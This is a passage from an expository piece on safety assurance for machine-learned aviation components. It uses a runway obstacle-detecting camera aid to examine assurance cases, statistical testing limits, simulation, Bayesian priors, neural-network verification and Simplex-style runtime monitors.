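Here P(E | C) and P(E | not C) are the probabilities of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose an adequate camera aid would pass a test on clear daytime pictures with probability 0.99, and an inadequate one with probability 0.90. Passing that test scores only 0.04, using base-10 logarithms. If an inadequate aid would pass a test on unlit trucks with probability 0.10, passing that test scores about 1. The probabilities are judgements, but to estimate them the assessor has to consider how easily an inadequate aid could have produced the same result.

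### When is an Assurance 2.0 case finished?

As part of the method, developers are supposed to look for defeaters, which are doubts about their own case, then investigate each one and record the result. While a doubt is open, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim. The developers can refute the doubt, change the case or the system to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt if they can show that the risk is negligible. They also have to consider how many residual doubts there are, because ten minor ones left over from an automated code check might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

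In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider an assurance case finished when "no credible new information would change the assessment", and they call such a case indefeasible. This standard is demanding, and someone still has to decide what is credible and how much risk is negligible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set such thresholds themselves.

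The standard is especially hard to meet for a learned component, because nobody knows all the features the model relies on. A reader happened to notice one of them, the beacons. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, concede that the near-complete understanding they require of critical components is infeasible for machine learning. Developers can still use the method to improve a case for the aid, but they would struggle to defend a claim that the part about the model is indefeasible.

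### Why multiplying confidence figures can mislead

Regulators might like a single number for how confident they should be in the top claim. Several methods produce one by asking assessors how likely each lowest-level claim is to be true, then combining the answers up the tree. These numbers are degrees of belief, so 95% confidence that the aid meets its limit doesn't mean the aid detects 95% of trucks.

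The simplest method is to multiply. If assessors have 95% confidence in each of the camera aid's four subclaims, their confidence in the top claim is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. This is correct if the top claim needs all four and the doubts about them are independent. The figure is 80% if at most one subclaim can be false, and 95% if a shared doubt means that all four are either true or false together.

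Suppose the developers now save money by skipping the rerun on the aircraft's computer and deleting the subclaim it supported. The product rises to 0.95³, or 86%, even though the case is worse. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out this effect in their own method. They replied that the deletion breaks the argument because nothing now connects the tested model to the installed one, so assessors would have to repair the step and judge it again. That is true, but assessors could not detect the break from the product alone.

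Multiplying confidence levels also wrongly lowers confidence when a second check supports the same claim. Suppose one team reruns the test pictures to check that the installed model matches the tested one, and another team analyses the two computers' arithmetic. Assessors are 90% confident that each check is sufficient by itself. Multiplying gives 81%, but the claim holds if either check is sound. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 1% of the time, so confidence should be 99%. If the checks always fail together, confidence should still be 90%.

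Multiplying the confidence in each item of evidence gives the lowest results for large cases. The safety case for the pedestrian emergency brake has 34 items of evidence. If a top claim depended on that many items and assessors had 95% confidence in each, the product would be 17%.

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended multiplication for general use, because it always gives very low figures for the top-level claim and largely ignores the structure of the argument. In their replacement, the formula depends on why a claim has several subclaims. For example, the subclaims may cover different circumstances or support the same point in different ways.

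Other methods of quantifying confidence have problems too. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway altered the examples in twelve published proposals and could make every proposal give an implausible result. They also observed that inventors usually offer an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. Work continues on methods that record belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, but *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) again relies on a simple example.

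Confidence expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways. A number can therefore help assessors compare two versions of a case or find the subclaim that most needs work, but the evidence doesn't support using it as a pass mark.

### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, had a completed safety case when it caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, and the government published the report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

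The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many it had left this way. These included H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe, which the project team later rated "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

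Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The review also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The review is therefore evidence that people can spend a lot of money on a worthless safety case, but not that safety cases are a bad idea in general.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists twelve shortcomings in military safety cases generally. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the aircraft wrote the cases, the people who flew and maintained it had little say, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Haddon-Cave also warns about Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), having seen diagrams yards long. Because the top goal is that the system is safe, writers may work backwards from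 that conclusion.

The review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house with front-line staff, and renaming them "Risk Cases". In *Nimrod Review*, a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that better management would be enough. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. An engineer whose job is to argue that the camera aid is safe will collect the tests it passed, but has no particular reason to look for unlit trucks. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that this closely matches Haddon-Cave's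 findings. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objects that Leveson gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support the claim. Wilkinson helped develop Britain's offshore safety case rules and so has a stake in the matter, but the objection seems fair. The argument about bias doesn't depend on the accident rates, and Wilkinson accepts that it is important.

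Wilkinson's answer is to have someone independent challenge the case. British and Australian offshore regulators examine each case rigorously, and Wilkinson thinks Leveson gives their role too little attention. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, though, so sign-off by a separate organisation proves little. For the camera aid, a useful reviewer would need access to the pictures themselves, enough knowledge of airports to notice the beacons, and the authority to refuse approval.

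Explicit defeaters address the bias more directly, because they make looking for contrary evidence part of the author's job. Diemert and colleagues cite several reports of practitioners using them on real systems to counter the bias. But the team writing the case often chooses the doubts, and it can choose easy ones. Some researchers have proposed measuring confidence by the number of defeaters resolved, which would encourage teams to do so. A team that had resolved 49 out of 50 would seem to be doing better than one that had resolved 8 out of 10, even if the one it had left unresolved was the unlit truck. Researchers also disagree about whether answering a defeater should add confidence or only restore the confidence lost when the doubt was raised.

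Another reply is to write the case during design. The Nimrod safety case covered an aircraft whose dangerous pipework dated from about 1969. Early proponents of structured safety cases never intended them to come so late. *Safety Case Development*, which proposed a goal-based notation, included a process for fitting the case into development, and AMLAS builds the argument stage by stage. If the camera aid's developers had drafted their subclaim about representative pictures before staging the scenes, they would have had to say what "representative" meant for a truck at night. Somebody might then have asked about beacons, and the developers could still have fixed the problem by switching them off for half the photographs.

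Writing the assurance case early probably helps most, because a team is more willing to hear bad news before it has spent the money. The developers would still be biased, because they want their product to succeed, so they would need an outsider to challenge the case.

### Do assurance cases improve safety?

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main study of effectiveness they found, by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature, which contained very little systematic empirical work, and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and colleagues regard published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

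A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra looked at the perceived benefits and drawbacks of Britain's safety case rules. In the passages that Wilkinson quotes, Vectra found good support for the view that the rules helped companies identify and control hazards. Companies had to review their operations systematically, some for the first time. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. These findings make it plausible that writing a safety case helps people notice hazards, but they reflect opinions rather than accident rates.

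Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners recruited through their own professional networks. The most common ways of gaining confidence in an assurance case were peer review, defeaters and checklists. Participants preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. They also complained of extra work, inadequate guidance and subjective results. The interviews show how some practitioners judge cases, but the convenience sample was small and the study didn't check their judgements against later failures, so we can't tell from it whether those judgements are right.

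It would be difficult to test directly whether writing a safety case makes a system safer. If it halved the camera aid's misses from one a century to one every two centuries, researchers would need many centuries of accident records to detect the difference. Companies also rarely publish their safety cases, and they are unlikely to build the same aircraft twice so that researchers can compare methods.

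The same gap affects most other safety practices, including the detailed prescriptive standards that some engineers prefer, so regulators can't use accident data to choose between a standard and an assurance case. They have decades of service experience with avionics built to DO-178C and its predecessors, but no comparable record for a component like the camera aid's model. An applicant therefore has to explain why the evidence is sufficient, and an assurance case is a reasonable way to do that.

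## How much can testing show?

One subclaim in the camera aid's assurance case is that the developers tested it on enough occupied runways. The number they need depends on the miss rate they want to demonstrate.

If the aid's true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that it detects n obstacles in a row is (1 − p)^n. An aid that misses 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 occupied runways without a miss, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. The chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 runways. If an aid completes 30,000 trials without a miss, testers can say that an aid with a miss rate at or above the limit would do this well at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% confidence, but it doesn't mean that the aid has a 95% probability of meeting its limit. More generally, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 shows that after n trials without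 a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If the aid misses one runway during the test, the testers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim, or about 63,000 if it misses two. The fleet meets only 100 occupied runways a year, so collecting the evidence in normal operation would take 300 years with no misses and 470 years with one.

A good aid could also fail this test. An aid that misses 1 in 20,000 occupied runways, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends power analysis, which sets the number of tests by limiting both the chance of accepting a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one. The testers would need about 200,000 occupied-runway trials to give this aid an 80% chance of passing while keeping a 5% chance of accepting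 an aid that misses at the permitted rate.

### One failure in a billion hours

If the camera controlled the landing by itself, the limit would be about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure. The fleet would take 1,500 years to fly that many hours with two-hour flights.

Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

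Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without a failure. To expect a median of a billion hours before the next failure, the observer would therefore have to see a billion hours of failure-free operation.

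Fixing each fault and continuing the test improves reliability more and more slowly. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less.

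Butler and Finelli identified an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. The advisory camera aid is close to such a system. At a tenth of a second per picture, a computer could process 30,000 pictures in 50 minutes. The difficulty is obtaining 30,000 independent pictures that represent the runways where the aid will be used.

### Independence, representativeness and change

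Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how much a system's estimated failure rate depends on whether the model's errors are independent. In Pai's example, a camera system looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. It examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six. The system must not fail to confirm a sign in more than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. If the model misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the system fails about 5 times in 100,000, a quarter of the allowed rate.

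But successive video frames are not independent, because they show the same sign in the same light. In the extreme case, where all 12 detections succeed or fail together, the system fails 10% of the time, 500 times the allowance. Pai assumes independence only to derive requirements for the model and warns that engineers cannot use it to verify the finished component. For the runway aid, 30,000 frames from 1,000 staged scenes may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials. They would then support a limit of 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times too high.

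Doubts about whether test results are independent can make a longer failure-free record less convincing. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated the worst-case confidence of an assessor who is unsure whether a classifier's results are independent. As failure-free results accumulated, confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. A long failure-free run might come from an unreliable classifier working in persistently easy conditions rather than from a reliable one.

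The trials must also represent the conditions of use. Suppose the aid misses 1 in 1,000 occupied runways in haze and 1 in 100,000 otherwise. If 5% of occupied runways are in haze, it misses about 6 in 100,000 overall and meets its limit. If the airline then opens routes where 20% are in haze, the same aid misses about 21 in 100,000, about twice the limit, even though every approach is still inside the operational design domain. This change in conditions is called distribution shift, and engineers can estimate its effect from the original test only if the testers reported results for haze separately.

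Other shifts involve conditions that were never in the data. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) treats such conditions as certain to arise in service.

Finally, the count applies to one version of the system. If the developers retrain the model after 29,000 clean trials, they have to start again or justify carrying some of the evidence over.

### Simulation

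A simulator can produce 30,000 occupied runways in any weather without endangering anybody. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled military systems, directs programmes to include simulation in their test strategies for infrequent and dangerous conditions. Officials must first verify, validate and accredit the simulation, concentrating on how faithfully it represents the system's performance and environment. Testers must also track the simulator's hardware and software versions.

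Suppose the camera aid's developers validate their simulator by staging 300 real scenes, recreating each one in the simulator, and comparing the results. The disagreements that matter are scenes in which the aid detects the simulated truck but misses the real one. If the developers find none in 300 scenes, such disagreements could still occur in up to 1% of scenes, by the 3/n rule. The aid's real miss rate could therefore be as high as its simulated miss rate plus 1%. Even after 30,000 simulated runs without a miss, the developers could show only that the real miss rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that disagreements occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenes, they would need to stage about 30,000 real scenes, and the simulator was meant to avoid that much real-world testing.

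Engineers may have other grounds for trusting a simulator. For example, geometry determines how many pixels a truck fills at three kilometres, and they can check that calculation directly. The simulator's rendering of wet tarmac's texture or a low sun's glare is harder to justify, and a learned model may be sensitive to either. If it is, the simulated miss rate is only as credible as the argument that those details are realistic enough.

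Simulators also let testers run rare, dangerous scenes more often than they occur in practice, then correct for this when calculating the overall failure rate. This technique, called importance sampling, saves the most effort when testers know where failures are likely. If the aid's misses are scattered unpredictably, testers don't know which scenes to run more often. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with mathematical analysis of a program's paths, and finds the combination particularly useful when failures are rare but concentrated in particular regions of the input space.

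### Covering conditions and searching for failures

In combinatorial testing, testers list the parameters that could matter and systematically try combinations of their values, regardless of how often each combination occurs in use. The developers' table of weather, light, runway and obstacle contained 208 combinations with something on the runway, so 208 pictures could cover them all. Even if those pictures were a representative sample, 208 results without a failure would support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than 1.4%.

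Coverage is still useful because a random sample can omit a dangerous combination. If 1 in 50,000 occupied runways has a person on wet asphalt at night, a random sample of 30,000 has a 55% chance of containing no example. Testers need to include that scene deliberately to find out whether the aid can handle it, and to sample randomly to estimate how often the aid fails overall. The Department of Defense suggests measuring which combinations of features occur in the operating environment but not in the test data, and how much the test data differ from the training data.

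Demonstrating the 1 in 10,000 limit separately for every combination would take 208 × 30,000 trials, or more than six million. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a more practical approach for learned components, in which engineers estimate the failure probability for each operating situation and update it as results arrive. It also observes that industry typically neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for an entire system. Safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

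In stress tests, testers try to make the system fail. They may feed it random inputs (fuzz testing), invalid inputs (negative testing) or adversarial inputs. This can find faults much faster than waiting for them to appear, but it doesn't give a failure rate. If testers find a paint pattern that hides a truck from the aid, they know that such a miss is possible. To estimate how often it will happen, they also need to know how many airport trucks carry something like that pattern.

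Passing a stress test is also weaker evidence for software than for a mechanical structure. A wing that survives more than its maximum expected load should survive smaller loads, but an aid that detects a truck in thick haze may miss one in clear air. Littlewood and Strigini consider stress testing of software mainly useful for debugging because software usually has no single scale of stress on which success at a high level implies success at a lower one.

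### Using prior evidence

Developers rarely begin a test knowing nothing about their system. They can use Bayes' theorem to combine what they already believe with the results, and so may need fewer trials. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious version for driverless cars. The assessor states only a prior confidence, θ, that the system meets a strict engineering goal, ε. The method then makes the least favourable assumption consistent with that statement, which places all the remaining doubt on failure rates just above the acceptable limit, p. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

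θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For the camera aid, p is 1 in 10,000. If the engineering goal is 1 in 1,000,000, the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the aid meets the goal | Occupied runways needed | Years of fleet operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 | 519 |
| 50% | 29,700 | 297 |
| 90% | 7,500 | 75 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

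The last row shows the risk in this approach. An assessor who is already 95% confident doesn't need to test at all, so any error in the prior passes directly into the conclusion.

The amount of testing a driverless car needs also depends on the assessor's prior confidence. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. By their method, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it causes no more of them than human drivers do. Zhao and colleagues found that an assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

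The aid's developers might try to justify a prior of 90% with their record on earlier projects. Littlewood and Strigini considered a company whose development method had succeeded in all n of its previous projects. Without other information, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the developers would need eight successes to reach 90%. Success here means meeting the goal of 1 miss in 1,000,000, and demonstrating that would take about three million trials without a miss for each earlier product. The earlier products would also have to be similar to the new one, and software has no accepted measure of similarity.

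Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong prior could instead come from a simple conventional safety system that backs up the learned one. This is more plausible because engineers can verify such a system by established methods, but much of the confidence then comes from the backup rather than the model.

Prior evidence also affects how much testing an update needs. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident. According to Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles without a fatal accident. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version needed. In aviation, a developer who retrains a model every few months would therefore need a very good argument that each version is at least as safe as the last.

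### Four kinds of data set

All these calculations fail if the developers have tuned the model to the test. The Department of Defense's manual therefore distinguishes four kinds of data set:

| Data set | Purpose | Access and content |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Developers use it; testers may not use it to judge operational performance |
| Validation | Checking learning and tuning settings | Comes from the same population as the training data |
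| Test | Finding the trained model's capabilities and limitations | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance | Testers withhold it from developers; it has no examples in common with the other three |

The independent set protects against developers who, like the company with fifty versions of its model, report only the best result. If each version's miss rate is exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of a clean result on 30,000 occupied runways. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one version passes is 92%. The chance would be lower if the versions were related, but a claim of 95% confidence would still be too strong. A fresh test of the chosen version removes the advantage of picking the best of fifty results, provided the developers don't then use the new result to choose another version and try again.

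Withholding pictures for testing is not enough if they share a flaw with the training data. If testers had set aside a tenth of the developers' staged night scenes, every truck in them would still have had a flashing beacon. The department therefore requires the independent set to represent operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include both new and familiar kinds of example. It also expects the set to grow over time.

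Adding unusual examples makes the test harder, but the overall score no longer estimates the miss rate in service. If unlit trucks appear in 20% of the independent set but on 2% of real occupied runways, testers have to report the groups separately or weight them by how often they occur in service. The manual calls for both operational realism and new conditions, so testers need to decide which results to use for which claim. Its procedures focus on supervised learning, and it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature.

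### Do test scores predict performance in use?

Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that some industrial teams had predicted the reliability of conventional software from representative tests and later confirmed the predictions in use. Those methods suited relatively modest reliability goals and depended on test inputs matching the statistical pattern of inputs in service. That match is harder to achieve for camera images than for the inputs to many conventional programs.

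Recent research on safety-critical learned components has done more to explain when a test score should predict performance in service than to measure how often it does, so it gives little support for treating a good score as a forecast. Pai's 2025 paper derives the performance a model would need but leaves robust validation of the method to future work. Salako and Muhammad illustrate their 2026 analysis with an invented log of a car's safety monitor and do not compare test scores with a service record. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, concludes that engineers need better methods for managing uncertainty in these models.

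Salako and Muhammad show that a service record should distinguish false alarms from misses. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred can be far too optimistic about how many further successes are needed to regain confidence. In one of their cases, after a very long clean run and a single failure, an assessor with the detailed record needed about a thousand times as many successes to regain the same confidence as one without it. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each case. If a car brakes and nothing happens, analysts may have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

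The runway aid's misses would be harder to count than its false alarms. A false alarm is audible, but a miss goes unnoticed unless a pilot, a controller or a later review of the video finds the obstacle. Even with perfect records, the first year of service would provide only 100 relevant trials. An aid that missed 5% of occupied runways would almost certainly miss at least one in that year, so early monitoring could catch a test result that was badly wrong. Monitoring could not distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 from the required 1 in 10,000, because an aid with either rate would probably have no misses that year.

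## Can proofs or a separate safety monitor make up for what testing cannot show?

Since developers would need about 30,000 occupied runways to test the aid against its limit of 1 miss in 10,000, engineers also gain confidence in two other ways. They can prove mathematically that the model behaves acceptably on every input in a set, including inputs that nobody tested. They can also accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and add a safety monitor, a separate component that checks the model during use and can warn, block or switch to a safe fallback. Proof works well when engineers can describe the dangerous inputs in numbers, and a monitor works well when it doesn't share the model's weaknesses, but both conditions are hard to meet for a system that uses a camera.

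### What a proof covers

In neural-network verification, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to prove that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in the set. The program may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in the set that gives an unacceptable output) or run out of time.

A toy network with two inputs shows how this works:

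h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

y = 2·h2 − h1

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, x2 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the output y must never fall below 0.6. A tester could try a million input pairs and still not rule out an untested pair that makes y fall below 0.6.

The simplest proof method passes intervals, rather than single values, through the network. The difference x1 − x2 lies in [0.1, 0.5], so h1 does too. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0.5, 0.9], so h2 does too. The lower bound on y is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the upper bound is 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

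The interval [0.5, 1.7] is sound, meaning that it contains every value y can take. But it is too wide to show that the network meets its requirement, because 0.5 is below 0.6. In fact y can never equal 0.5, because x1 would have to be 0.4 in one hidden unit and 0.6 in the other. Both ReLUs in this network always receive positive numbers, so we can drop them and simplify y to x1 + 3·x2. The exact range of y is therefore [0.7, 1.5], which meets the requirement.

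One remedy is to split the input set and bound each part separately. If we cut the range of x1 at 0.5, the interval method gives a lower bound of 0.6 for the first half and 0.7 for the second, which proves the requirement.

The work grows quickly when a ReLU's input can be positive or negative. If x2 could reach 0.5, x1 − x2 could fall below zero, and the program might have to treat the two cases separately. With 300 such units there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Good programs avoid examining most of them, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

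### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tried their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified avionics might not have enough memory. Developers had therefore trained 45 small networks, totalling less than three megabytes, to replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because a network's inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested points.

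They checked ten properties. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Checking another property took about 110 hours of computing across 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. A third property failed on 35 networks, but they later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the counterexamples showed a flaw in the requirement rather than in the networks.

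These proofs leave most of the networks' behaviour unexamined. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that they establish selected properties, but do not show that a network follows the intended policy across all its inputs. A correct answer at each moment also does not guarantee a safe flight. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites a 2022 paper whose title calls the compressed early prototype "unsafe". That paper analysed the network in closed loop, following its successive commands together with the aircraft's movements.

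### What the tools can handle now

ACAS Xu has since become an easy benchmark. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. Other results from the competition show how far the methods now reach:

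| Network | Property | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The label survives small changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18, all proved |
| A cut-down YOLO object detector for pictures of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object | 66 of 72, all proved |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust, with many hard cases chosen on purpose | The label survives small changes to every pixel | 38 of 60 |
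| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | The label survives small changes to every pixel | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

The number of parameters alone evidently doesn't determine the difficulty. The tools also check other properties, such as whether a network that estimates a machine part's remaining life gives a lower estimate as wear increases, or whether a learned controller keeps a small drone stable. The percentages are not general success rates, though, because people who propose benchmarks often remove easy cases or select hard ones.

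The object detector most resembles the runway aid, but its small pictures are a serious limitation. If a distant truck spanned 8 pixels in a 2,000-pixel-wide picture from the aid's camera, it would span about a fifth of a pixel once the picture was shrunk to 52 pixels wide. Developers could crop the picture instead, but ordinary software would then have to choose the right crops, and the proof would have to cover each one.

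Verification tools can also be wrong. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, received one penalty for an incorrect result, while another leading tool, NeuralSAT, received 94. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that engineers don't have to trust the tool itself. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds its results. An applicant would have to show that the proof still holds for the installed version, just as developers have to rerun their tests after converting the model.

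### Why "this image shows an obstacle" resists specification

An ACAS Xu engineer can express "close and directly ahead" as ranges for five numbers. The runway aid's equivalent would be the set of all pictures with an obstacle on the runway, which nobody can write down, just as nobody could write a rule for recognising a truck.

Engineers therefore start from a photograph that a person has labelled, and try to prove that the model's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. Such a proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all show the same truck in the same place with a little noise. The next truck the aid meets will almost certainly produce a picture that none of these proofs cover. Proving the property for every test picture would answer one of EASA's questions, whether small disturbances can change the output, but the developers would still have to photograph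 just as many different trucks.

A stable answer may also be wrong. A model that always reports a clear runway is perfectly stable, but it is wrong whenever the runway is blocked. Bloomfield and Rushby make this objection to much of the work on robustness, since engineers need accurate perception. Two of the robust classifiers in the competition labelled only about 57% of their ordinary test pictures correctly.

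Some researchers have tried to describe changes in the world instead of changes in pixels. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) worked out how each pixel changes when a camera moves or turns in front of a flat scene, then applied the method to a network that tells pilots whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of test images against camera shifts of 10 centimetres, which an airliner on approach covers in about a seven-hundredth of a second, and only 1% against rotations of one degree.

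The network may still work on the other images, since a verifier can fail to prove something that is true. The developers had also not trained the network for robustness. Even so, the figures show that proof is far from covering a whole runway approach for this kind of network. The assumption that the scene is flat suits a runway better than a truck standing on it, although the mathematics also works for three-dimensional objects when the camera only rotates.

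Another approach is to train a second network that generates pictures from a few numbers. In one competition benchmark, this network generates a picture of a vehicle ahead from a distance and four numbers for the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. Engineers can state the property they want to prove in terms of those five inputs, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 cases. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce. If it never produces a truck in low sun, the proof doesn't cover that case, just as tests in a simulator without glare don't cover glare.

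### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to prove much about the learned component. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version in which a learned controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks whether it can safely continue. If it can't, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

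The fallback only has to keep the system safe, not do the same job as the learned controller. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, AI flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. Engineers can assure both conventional systems without knowing how the AI chooses its route.

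This design could also solve the problem of updates. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this promise separation. The safety case would rest on the checking mechanism, so developers could retrain or replace the learned component without repeating the argument. According to the paper, a widely used way of certifying these systems violates the conditions for separation. An automatic landing system would clearly violate them if its monitor got its information about the runway only from the camera model, because retraining the model would also change that information.

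### What must the monitor detect, and how early?

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work, which may be well before anything looks wrong. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) defines the condition for this. There must be a set of states in which the safety layer always has a safe action that leads to another state in the set. The system has to start inside the set, and the monitor must never approve an action that breaks the safety rules. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and needs 3 seconds to turn must therefore begin its turn at least 60 metres from the boundary it must not cross.

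Suppose the runway camera controls an automatic landing. The fallback is for a conventional autopilot to fly a go-around, abandoning the landing and climbing away. The aircraft approaches at 70 metres a second, the monitor takes 2 seconds to confirm an obstacle, and the aircraft then needs 13 seconds to stop descending and climb clear. The monitor must therefore detect the obstacle at least 1,050 metres away. A detector with a range of 600 metres would detect it too late, even if it never missed an obstacle within that range.

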